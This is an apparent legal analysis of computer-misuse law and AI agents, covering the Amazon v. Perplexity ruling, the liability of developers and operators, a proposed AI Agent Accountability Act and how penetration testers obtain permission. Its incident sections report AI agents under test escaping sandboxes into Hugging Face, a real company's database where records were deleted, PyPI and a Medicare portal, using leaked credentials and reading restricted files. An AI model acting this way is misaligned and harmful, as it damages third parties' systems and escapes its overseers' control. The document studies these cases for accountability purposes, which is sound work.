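Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store, and it repeated this afterwards. The companies mainly disagreed about the label that a browser sends to websites to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have shown when Comet's Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon had temporarily blocked the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI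 Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) recounts that Amazon went to court after its own attempts to keep Comet out had failed.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. She thought the question was close, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon also easily met the $5,000 requirement, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

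Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) advised clients that if a website prohibits AI agents from entering accounts, continued access may be illegal even with the user's consent. The law firm Jones Day wrote on the legal site Mondaq that no court had previously applied the *Power Ventures* framework to AI agents.

The ruling upset people who had spent years trying to narrow the CFAA. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, repeats his earlier verdict that it was "a shockingly poor effort". He mainly objects that the district court ignored the most interesting fact in the case, that the agent was acting on its users' instructions. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) was more worried about research. Researchers who study discrimination in housing advertisements, for instance,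 may set up several accounts with different races, genders or languages. Under the district court's reasoning, a company that disliked the study could make it criminal just by sending a letter. The Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith security research, but that doesn't prevent a company from suing.

Amazon also had a supporting brief from the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers. There is a reasonable case for the injunction, because both facts that counted against Power Ventures were present. Amazon had told Perplexity clearly and repeatedly to stay out, and the accounts were behind passwords.

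### The reversal: whose computer knocked?

The injunction had little practical effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal. On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel set it aside. Judge Smith, writing for all three, concluded that Perplexity probably had not accessed Amazon's computers, so he did not need to decide whether Amazon could override its customers' permission.

The conclusion depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer. When the customer gives the Assistant a task, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then makes the request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

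Perplexity compared its agent's actions to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout, which nobody would call Apple entering the store. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't make decisions, whereas Perplexity had said that its agent "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the agent's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers were directing it.

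The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and Smith's reasoning starts with that word. It covers people and companies, and the Assistant is neither. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," he wrote, so the court had to identify the person using it to get in. He took the definition of access from *Van Buren*, which defines it as entering a computer system or a particular part of it. Under that definition, receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers. The customer entered them, with the Assistant's help.

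*Power Ventures* didn't prevent this conclusion, because the court there had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had considered only whether it had permission. The panel was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and under the rule of lenity judges must resolve real ambiguities in such a statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity had violated the statute, its customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a shopping assistant.

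California has a similar law with a broader definition of access, which includes causing a computer to process data. Amazon lost under that law too, because the panel thought the customer was still the one causing the access.

The panel also rejected Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had warned that the Assistant might not find shoppers the best price or delivery method and that it created security risks. The judges found the concern about price and delivery too abstract. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks.

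The panel was unusually explicit about the limits of its opinion. It ruled only on a preliminary injunction, so it predicted who would probably win without ending the case. It didn't rule on other claims, such as negligence, and it left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry.

### Criticism of the reversal

EFF, whose description of the system the court had adopted, welcomed the outcome and pointed out that "thorny questions of AI 'intent'" had not mattered. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. McCarthy considers the new precedent better than the old one, though he concedes that it isn't the outright rejection of *Power Ventures* some had hoped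 for.

The law professor Eric Goldman, who commented on McCarthy's article on his own blog, is less comfortable. He says courts will now have to examine exactly what a provider does to help its users, and at some "undefined and currently invisible line" the provider becomes the one acting. He expects inconsistent judgments and expensive lawsuits. In 2007, Ticketmaster won a case against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from the company. Under the new reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue the brokers instead.

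Goldman's worry about the line is well founded. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) likewise attributes the result to the facts that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's and that the user's browser sent the requests. But a company can change both facts without changing what the agent does. Suppose a developer runs the browser on its own servers and shows the customer a video of it. The agent would visit the same pages and make the same purchases, but the developer's machines would now be contacting Amazon. It would be strange if the criminal law depended on where the browser was installed, but if "access" means entry, it is hard to see what else the court could have relied on.

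The ruling also moves the risk to users. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might have a claim against the customer, and the panel noted that the company can still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman sees a dilemma. If websites can create legal barriers just by writing them into contracts, ordinary people will break rules they have never read. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and website owners need some power to exclude visitors, at least hostile ones.

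### The three security-test cases

Perplexity's defense would not help OpenAI much. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and set the task. No customer had chosen to visit Hugging Face or supplied the browser that made the requests. If the agents were tools, as the Ninth Circuit thought the Assistant was, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for the person using them.

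The act is clear, since the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. It is nearly as clear that they lacked authorization. They got in partly with exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, but a user who carelessly leaves a password in public has not given anyone permission to use it. Unlike Power Ventures, the agents did not have the users' agreement. In the terms of *Van Buren*, the gates were down and the agents opened them with other people's credentials, so the access was unauthorized even without a prior letter from Hugging Face.

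Damage in the legal sense is less certain. Copying private code probably doesn't count, but the agents also started their own programs on the company's clusters, which arguably impaired the integrity of those systems. Loss is easier to establish because it includes the cost of hiring outside forensic specialists and rebuilding machines, which very likely came to at least $5,000.

In the similar-name incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's database and deleted records, so the incident involves both access and damage. Deleting records impairs the integrity and availability of data, which probably meets the harm requirement of the American damage offenses. Under section 17 of the UK Act, or any similar rule, the testers' permission doesn't count, because they weren't entitled to control access to the real company's computers. The company's weak protection doesn't matter either,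 since none of the three statutes requires strong security.

It is less clear who accessed the victim's systems in Anthropic's cases, because Irregular had built the exercises and Anthropic had supplied the model. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a court would ask whose machines contacted the victim and who controlled the agent at the time. Under the Australian test, both companies could have substantially contributed to the access.

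The PyPI incident is the most awkward, since it consists of several acts with different answers:

- Mythos 5 registered an account on PyPI and uploaded a package. PyPI lets anyone with an account do this, so the gate was arguably up, although its rules forbid malware. Whether a rule of that kind can close a gate is the question that the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*.
- Fifteen systems, apparently all at security companies, ran the package. A company that checks unknown packages for malware has agreed to run them, but it hasn't agreed to hand over its credentials.
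- The model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its live database. This is unauthorized access on any reading.

The American offense of transmitting a harmful program would cover the upload only if somebody intended to cause damage and damage followed, but it would not require deciding who entered which system. Australia also treats malware separately. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists creating and distributing malicious software among the offenses in the Criminal Code.

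### The Medicare portal's open entrance

Authorization is harder to judge in the Medicare portal incident than in the other three, because the agent probably entered through guest access that was open to everyone. If the agent had only requested spending reports, there would be no offense. A visitor to a public system has a right to access it under the Budapest Convention and is authorized to do so under *Van Buren*.

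But the agent also made the server carry out its instructions and read internal program files. American and British law would both probably treat this as unauthorized. Under *Van Buren*, some areas of a system can be open and others off limits. *Morris* is even closer to this case, since Morris also exploited holes in features available to him to do something they weren't intended for. Under the UK definition, Services Australia had consented to one kind of access, ordering reports, and the agent used another.

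Those comparisons are useful, but the computer was in Australia, and Australian offenses can apply to conduct abroad if the result occurs there. The main issue would therefore be whether the agent reached restricted data. A defense lawyer could argue that it didn't, because the portal required no password, its code openly listed internal file paths, and the server carried out whatever the reporting page passed to it. If nothing checked who could read those files, no access control system restricted them, and the basic offense wouldn't apply even if the access was unwelcome.

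The prosecution would reply that a flawed access control system is still an access control system. Guest access limited visitors to requesting reports and did not let them open program files, so the agent had to find a vulnerability before it could read any. If a system no longer counted as access control once somebody got past it, the offense would not cover any computer that had been broken into. This seems the better argument, but it depends on technical facts that are not public, such as whether the server assigned permissions to guest accounts and whether the files had any protection apart from the reporting page.

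The refusals that Prime Minister Albanese described could decide the matter. If the server was checking the agent's permissions and turning it away, the refusals are direct evidence of an access control system and a sign that access was not authorized. If the server was only rejecting badly formed requests, they prove neither. The credentials are also relevant, because a password in a settings file suggests that some part of the system was supposed to be closed, although it doesn't show that the file itself was.

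The test file helps the prosecution slightly. Under the Code, modifying data includes adding to it, so the agent arguably modified data on the server as well as reading it. But the more serious modification offense requires recklessness about impairment, and a small file that the agent wrote and read back is unlikely to have impaired anything. The realistic charge in the Medicare case would therefore be the basic offense, which carries a maximum of two years in prison.

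A similar analysis leads to different results for the milder Australian cases. The credentials for the New South Wales crime map hardly restricted anyone, since every visitor's browser apparently receives them. The exposed key at the Victorian Department of Health is closer to a real restriction, because a key normally exists to keep out people who don't have it.

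## Whether anyone has the required intent

To prove an offense, a prosecutor would have to show both that the Medicare agent reached restricted data and that a person or company meant to get in. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, writes that hacking law "assumes a human intended the break-in", and in the four main cases no human chose the victim.

US Justice Department rules require prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, when the access happened, why it was unauthorized (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). By the companies' accounts, OpenAI's staff did not learn that their agents had entered Hugging Face's systems until days after the intrusion ended, and Anthropic found its incidents in old records. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would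 not look to a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today". British and Australian prosecutors would have similar trouble with the knowledge requirement in their access offenses.

Lawyers and other commentators have suggested several ways to supply the missing intent, but most of these suggestions supply something else, such as an act or a degree of carelessness.

### The agent as the company's tool

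On the simplest view, an agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. The Ninth Circuit took roughly this view of Perplexity's shopping assistant. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reads the ruling to mean that a person does the accessing, and that it is hard to work out which person. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* cites the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, who thinks it is the operator. He says a company whose security testing tool runs on somebody else's AI is still "fully liable if something goes wrong".

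This theory identifies who performed the act, but it doesn't show what that party intended. If a farmer's driverless tractor leaves his field and flattens a neighbor's greenhouse, he will probably have to pay for the greenhouse, but nobody would conclude he wanted it flattened. Kolochenko's answer works much better for deciding who should pay for the damage than for supporting a criminal charge.

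*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a carmaker's remote software update caused damage that the company did not intend. A federal court in Georgia held that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. Porsche, like Robert Morris with his worm, intended the access but not the damage. It chose to send the update to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI never chose to send anything to Hugging Face.

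The theory is most useful when the user wants a break-in. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats an agent that follows an order to hack as an instrument, no different in principle from older software. FBI Director Kash Patel seems mainly interested in such cases. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act".

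By that standard, the FBI would not pursue OpenAI or Anthropic, because they built general-purpose models. But Patel was describing how the FBI would use its resources, not the limits of the law. He also argued that it would be wrong to punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal later altered. That worry is reasonable, but in the four main cases the developer's own model did the damage during the developer's own tests or research tasks, and no criminal had altered it.

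### Intent inferred from design

Defendants seldom admit their intent, so juries usually infer it from the defendants' actions. In *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, the programmer mortoray (2026) applies this reasoning to AI companies. A company chooses what its model learns from, rewards the behavior it wants during training, and decides which tools and connections the model gets. All the companies involved have advertised models for security work, which includes finding ways into systems. On this argument, a model that breaks into a system is doing what its makers designed it to do.

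OpenAI trained its main research model for persistence, made its models less inclined to refuse cyber tasks, ran them without the usual classifiers and told them to exploit security flaws. A jury could reasonably infer from these choices that OpenAI wanted models that were good at breaking into systems.

Removing safeguards does not by itself show that OpenAI wanted its models to break into other companies. It removed them to measure what the models could do, and it would hardly have built a sandbox if it had hoped they would attack outsiders. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to do this. Masnick thinks the agents did literally what their makers asked, which was to accomplish a goal by any means necessary. That fairly describes Anthropic's tests, which set no limits on where the model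 could look, but it doesn't fit ExploitGym, where the instructions named one permitted weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

mortoray also argues that intent carries over from one target to another, so that someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in a different one still has the intent. This seems to fit the similar-name incident very well. The testers ordered an attack on a company of a certain name, and the model attacked a company of that name. But criminal law normally carries over a guilty intention, as when a person shoots at one man and hits another. The testers had every right to attack their own practice system, so they had no guilty intention to carry over.

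The essay reasonably objects that the best evidence of what a company wanted from its model is in training records the company keeps private. Investigators could demand those records, and the case for intent would be stronger if the records showed staff deliberately rewarding a model for entering strangers' systems.

### Willful blindness after earlier warnings

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. Alston & Bird suggest that the doctrine could apply to companies that deploy capable agents and avoid finding out how the agents reach their goals. In the leading case, a patent dispute called *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, which is a stricter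 standard than recklessness.

OpenAI had plenty of warnings, from the agents' forbidden internet access in May to their takeover of the package service in June. Alston & Bird list ignoring warnings and disabling safety controls among the facts that could make a case of unexpected behavior look worse, and OpenAI arguably did both.

Even so, this probably falls short of willful blindness. OpenAI's responders investigated the takeover and rebuilt the service, though badly, and that is nearly the opposite of avoiding the facts. The leaders in charge either didn't know about the agents' message board or didn't understand it. A prosecutor would need more, such as a message telling staff not to look into where the agents were going. It is also uncertain whether a court would combine what several employees separately knew and treat it as the company's knowledge.

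Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, thinks that knowledge becomes easier to prove with every incident. He told Johnson that only the first organization could plead ignorance of what its model might do. This argument has little force against the four main cases, because both of OpenAI's intrusions happened before its July announcement and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations two days after it. The argument is stronger for later cases, but knowing that a model can break into systems is still different from knowing that it will do so in a particular run. Similarly, a carmaker knows that some of its cars will hit pedestrians, but this doesn't make each collision intentional.

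The Medicare portal incident is closer to another of Alston & Bird's scenarios, in which a user gives a broad goal to an agent with known hacking ability. The firm thinks a court might ask in that case whether the intrusion was so foreseeable that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. OpenAI would answer that it had asked for a spending figure and expected the model to find it in published statistics.

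### Recklessness

Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, is more open to a prosecution. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent got loose and caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. In a letter to OpenAI quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, Senator Josh Hawley called both the test and the company's failure to act on what it discovered "reckless".

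Cohen and colleagues think the CFAA's offense of recklessly causing damage fits best. They say OpenAI arguably disregarded a known risk when it told a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it some connection to the outside. This is a persuasive description of OpenAI's conduct. But the offense still requires *intentional* access, as the statutory text they quote shows, and only the damage can be reckless. In both of their supporting cases, *Bowen* and *Morris*, the defendant meant to access the computers.

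They also advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and who approved it, because such a record can be a good defense. But the record could also help the prosecution, since recklessness usually requires awareness of a risk, and a memo that discusses the chance of an agent escaping proves that somebody was aware of it. The memo would help the company only if its precautions were sensible and staff had followed them.

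The British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a potential gap in the law over whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Such an offense would punish the release, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to enter the victim's computer.

### Attributing the agent's purpose to the company

The agents plainly meant to get into Hugging Face. If their purpose counted as OpenAI's, OpenAI would have the required intent. In a passage Johnson quotes, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that any long report on the intrusion "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

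Ohm's substitution has a basis in law. American companies can be criminally liable for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, sometimes even when the employees disobey instructions. If an employee had written down that the user had authorized only the target server, and then attacked Hugging Face, that note would have been the prosecution's best evidence.

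But a prosecutor would have to treat the agent as a tool, so that OpenAI is the one who entered Hugging Face's systems, and also as something like an employee, so that the agent's purpose counts. Tools have no purposes, and the Ninth Circuit has held that Perplexity's assistant is neither a person nor a company under the CFAA. Congress could create a special rule for agents, but courts would be reluctant to invent one in a criminal case. Raj told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, this will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Ohm himself accepts that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human beings, could limit the use of hacking laws in some cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

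The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin had anticipated this problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so people could escape liability by using AI wherever the law depends on intention. They propose applying objective standards to the people and organizations that design, deploy and use the agents. A court could presume that those people and organizations intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or could hold them to a duty of reasonable care or to strict liability (liability without fault).

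The presumption would be open to challenge in an American criminal court. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not instruct a jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of voluntary acts. The jury may infer intent from the evidence, but the prosecution has to prove it. Reasonable care and strict liability fit civil law better.

### Negligence gets stricter with each incident

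A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove that the company intended or knew anything. Broadly, the victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker a comparison with a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. The owner doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could. Nelson added that he wasn't sure he would call the models tigers without locks. The comparison may be harsher than he intended, because courts traditionally hold keepers of wild animals strictly liable, even if the cage was well locked. Ohm wants Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers too.

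Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents is much more convincing here than it was for knowledge. What a careful company should foresee depends on past incidents, and in 2026 it changed within weeks. Before July, OpenAI had reason to expect that models would stray from an assigned route and might break into OpenAI's own systems. After July 21, every developer had reason to know that a model under test might attack another company. After July 30, they also had reason to know that a sandbox might be connected to the internet when everyone believed it was not. A company that repeated Anthropic's mistake today would have very little excuse.

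The AI Security Institute began its tests on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and deliberately left the internet connection open. It could hardly call its agents' behavior unforeseeable, although nobody could win damages over attempts that caused no known harm. Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, apparently thinks such behavior was foreseeable even before the announcement. Her view carries some weight because she is a former member of OpenAI's board, but she published it a week after the announcement, when it was easier to hold.

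American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, which include most cleanup costs. Cohen and colleagues see a private lawsuit under the CFAA as a possible route, since the statute lets victims recover such costs, but the plaintiff would have to prove a violation, including intentional access. The Next Web thinks Hugging Face is unlikely to sue a company with which it has been exchanging praise, so it may never test these rules in court.

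Lawmakers have already made civil claims somewhat easier, or tried to. Alston & Bird describe a California law under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't escape liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI, with a standard that Reason (2025) quotes as "failure to exercise reasonable care". Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would matter to a victim like Hugging Face, which was not using the models that attacked it.

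A finding of negligence would do little to help anyone who wants these intrusions legally classed as attacks, because it would mean the Hugging Face intrusion was an accident that OpenAI should have prevented.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to make this kind of carelessness a crime. It is separate from the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarizes three main provisions of the Hawley-Murphy bill, all of which would amend the CFAA.

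The first, as 葉 describes it, would make an operator criminally and civilly liable for knowing that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. This adds little to present law if the operator must know that the agent will cause damage, but a great deal if it is enough to know of a serious risk and run the agent anyway. Hawley's own description favors the broader reading, since he spoke of making users liable for, in Roll Call's words, "reckless deployment".

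The second provision concerns developers and is more radical. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The developer could be liable without knowing that the agent would attack anyone. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is low for a crime that, in Murphy's view, could send executives to prison. It is also lower than the "reckless design" that Hawley described, because a reckless person is normally aware of the risk.

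Nearly every strong general-purpose model can now do some hacking, and the leading developers publish test results that show this. So most cases under this provision would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Reasonable safeguards would excuse a developer even if its agent broke into somebody's system. Judging by the 2026 incidents, a court might look at whether the sandbox was sealed, whether filters were running, whether anyone responded to alerts and whether the agent had clear limits. Safety testers deliberately switch off some of these safeguards, so a court would have to decide whether good containment can make up for missing filters. If it can't, the law would punish people for running the tests that reveal how dangerous a model is.

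The third provision would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers, including for conspiracy and attempts. State enforcement could matter if the Justice Department shares Patel's narrow view of whom to pursue.

Bailey doubts that changing the statute would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. A special standard for AI agents would treat a company that carelessly released an agent more harshly than one that carelessly released an ordinary worm. Patel's worry about altered models also applies to the developer provision. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't stop users from removing its safeguards, and a court would have to decide what precautions were reasonable before release.

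### The Hugging Face intrusion under present law and the bill

Under the current CFAA, the unauthorized access is fairly clear and OpenAI is the obvious defendant, but the case probably fails on intent. OpenAI intended an attack on practice targets, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone there meant to reach Hugging Face or knew about the access while it was happening. The June warnings are good evidence of carelessness, but the CFAA requires intentional access, even for the offense that mentions recklessness. The intent requirement is the main answer to Schneier's question about why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI.

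The bill could not apply to the actual intrusion, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If the same events happened after it passed, OpenAI would be in much more trouble. It was testing the models' hacking ability, so it could not deny knowing that they might have it, and would have to argue that its safeguards were reasonable. It could point out that the sandbox had only one deliberate opening, and that the agents got through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. But staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert, and testing resumed two days after the service was taken down for repair. OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have caught the agents in time also suggests that a better safeguard was feasible. A court would probably find that the safeguards were not reasonable by July 7, even if they had been reasonable in May.

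| Case | Did a person intend to access the victim's system? | Main evidence of poor safeguards | Would the bill's developer provision apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No | Testing resumed soon after a break-in to the same service | Probably |
| Similar-name incident | No, though testers ordered an attack on a fictional company of that name | Open connection that Anthropic didn't know about, no scope | Quite possibly |
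| PyPI incident | No | Open connection that Anthropic didn't know about, no scope | Quite possibly |
| Medicare portal incident | No | Experimental model without some of the usual safeguards | Uncertain |

The Medicare case is uncertain because OpenAI had set an ordinary research question, and few people in June would have thought it needed a safeguard against hacking. In Anthropic's two cases, blame is hard to divide. Anthropic developed the models and Irregular built the exercises, so each could argue that the missing safeguard was the other's job.

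## How security testers obtain permission

Professional penetration testers break into systems deliberately, whereas no human intended the break-ins in the four main cases. Testers get past a client's defenses, collect passwords and copy files. Doing the same to a stranger would involve several offenses under the computer misuse statutes. Their work is legal because the owner agreed to it beforehand, normally in writing.

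Security testers have detailed rules about what the owner must agree to. Two sources are NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), published in 2008, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a set of guidelines from experienced testers. Neither is law, but together they give a good idea of what a careful tester would obtain before starting.

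### What a valid permission contains

Permission has to come from the party that controls the system, and a client often controls less than it thinks. Its website may run on a hosting company's machines, and its customer records may sit in another firm's software. NIST advises that if someone else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* says of clients that "they do not speak for their third party providers." Testers also have to check what the client tells them. NIST recommends confirming that every public address the client lists really belongs to it, and PTES illustrates the risk with a hypothetical tester who breaks into a machine and learns afterwards that it belongs to a hospital.

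The permission then has to name the scope. NIST also calls for an "exclude list" of systems that testers may not touch, such as a payroll database that the company can't risk losing. PTES distinguishes scope, which is what to test, from rules of engagement, which are how to test it. Under those rules, for example, an owner may allow password guessing but not anything that could crash a server. NIST asks for prohibitions worded "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". A tester who wants to depart from the plan needs specific permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed it.

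The document also lists emergency contacts in case something goes wrong. PTES recommends two ways of reaching each contact at any hour. NIST's template includes criteria for halting the test and a procedure for resuming it. If testers cause an incident or find a real intruder, NIST recommends that they stop work on the affected systems until someone approves a restart.

Testers must also report to the client. They have to disclose critical flaws as soon as they find them, and NIST recommends recording every command they type. PTES discourages them from taking sensitive data just to prove they could, because they can show "that the vault door was opened without taking any of the money". A screenshot of the file list is often enough.

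A tester who ignores these terms has broken a contract and may also have committed a crime. Under the UK's definition, consent covers only a particular kind of access, so the scope document strongly affects whether a tester's access is an offense.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's judicial branch hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings and networks. Early on September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police, as their procedures required. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, they showed the deputies a letter that described the job and listed state employees who could vouch for them. The deputies called some of those employees and seemed satisfied. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had the two men arrested. They spent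 nearly 24 hours in custody on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools before they were released on $100,000 bail.

The main problem was that the judicial branch didn't control the building. Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a summary of a hearing the next month, records that the courthouse also held county offices unrelated to the courts, that the sheriff was responsible for its security, and that nobody had told the county about the test. Leonard insisted that only he could authorize such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The judicial branch had told Coalfire in 2015 that it didn't control the courthouses, but it may not have repeated this in 2019. Coalfire drafted the 2019 contract, and no lawyer for the judicial branch reviewed it. Tom McAndrew, Coalfire's chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity that his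 company had assumed the court system would have authority over a courthouse.

The two sides also disagreed about methods. The contract allowed lockpicking but not forcing doors open or subverting alarms. The testers had found a door unlocked, let it lock, and opened it again with a tool, which Leonard considered forcing it. The contract also required approval for tests outside the hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and judicial officials knew of no request for it. SC Magazine quotes their statement that the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers maintain that the client had specifically asked them to focus on covert entry after hours. One official listed on the letter didn't answer the phone, and another told the deputies he didn't believe the men had permission to break in.

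One state senator complained that a branch of government had "contracted with a company to commit crimes". Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on January 30, 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff in 2021 (Business Record, *Arrested security testers sue Dallas County, sheriff*, 2021) and won a $600,000 settlement in January 2026.

De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. The settlement is good evidence that the county expected to do badly in court, but the criminal case was dismissed and the lawsuit was settled, so neither case decided whether the judicial branch could permit entry to a county building.

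Even if the permission behind the testers' paperwork was defective, the paperwork showed that they honestly believed they had consent. That would be a strong defense to any offense that requires knowing there was no consent. But some others in their field thought the company should have prevented the problem. Chris Nickerson, who runs another testing firm, blamed poor planning and contract management. He said testers should know to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree.

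### Permission for strangers

A company can also give permission to the public. In a bug bounty program, it publishes rules for testing its systems and pays people who report flaws. Anthropic runs one through the platform HackerOne. Participants must use a HackerOne email address for any account they create and label their web requests with their username, so that Anthropic's security staff can tell researchers from intruders. NIST recommends listing the addresses of the testers' machines for the same reason.

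Some researchers test systems without the owner's invitation. In May 2022 the US Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It doesn't protect someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner, even if they call it research.

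The policy doesn't count as the owner's consent, and state prosecutors can still bring cases under state law. It also wouldn't cover the Medicare portal incident, because the agent was looking for a spending figure and wasn't testing anything.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no general exception for good-faith research, and security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain limits. Such a defense would be stronger than the American policy because a researcher could rely on it in court.

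Testing an AI model for dangerous behavior often means breaking the developer's terms of use, so researchers can lose their accounts or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to punish good-faith testing. But a developer can make that promise only about its own systems, so OpenAI couldn't make it on behalf of Hugging Face.

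### Cathedral and the limits of good faith

In October 2026 Anthropic was the target of an intrusion. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and to companies, reported that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi's headline, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026), uses the word "breached", while Chowdhary's, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), uses the weaker "reached".

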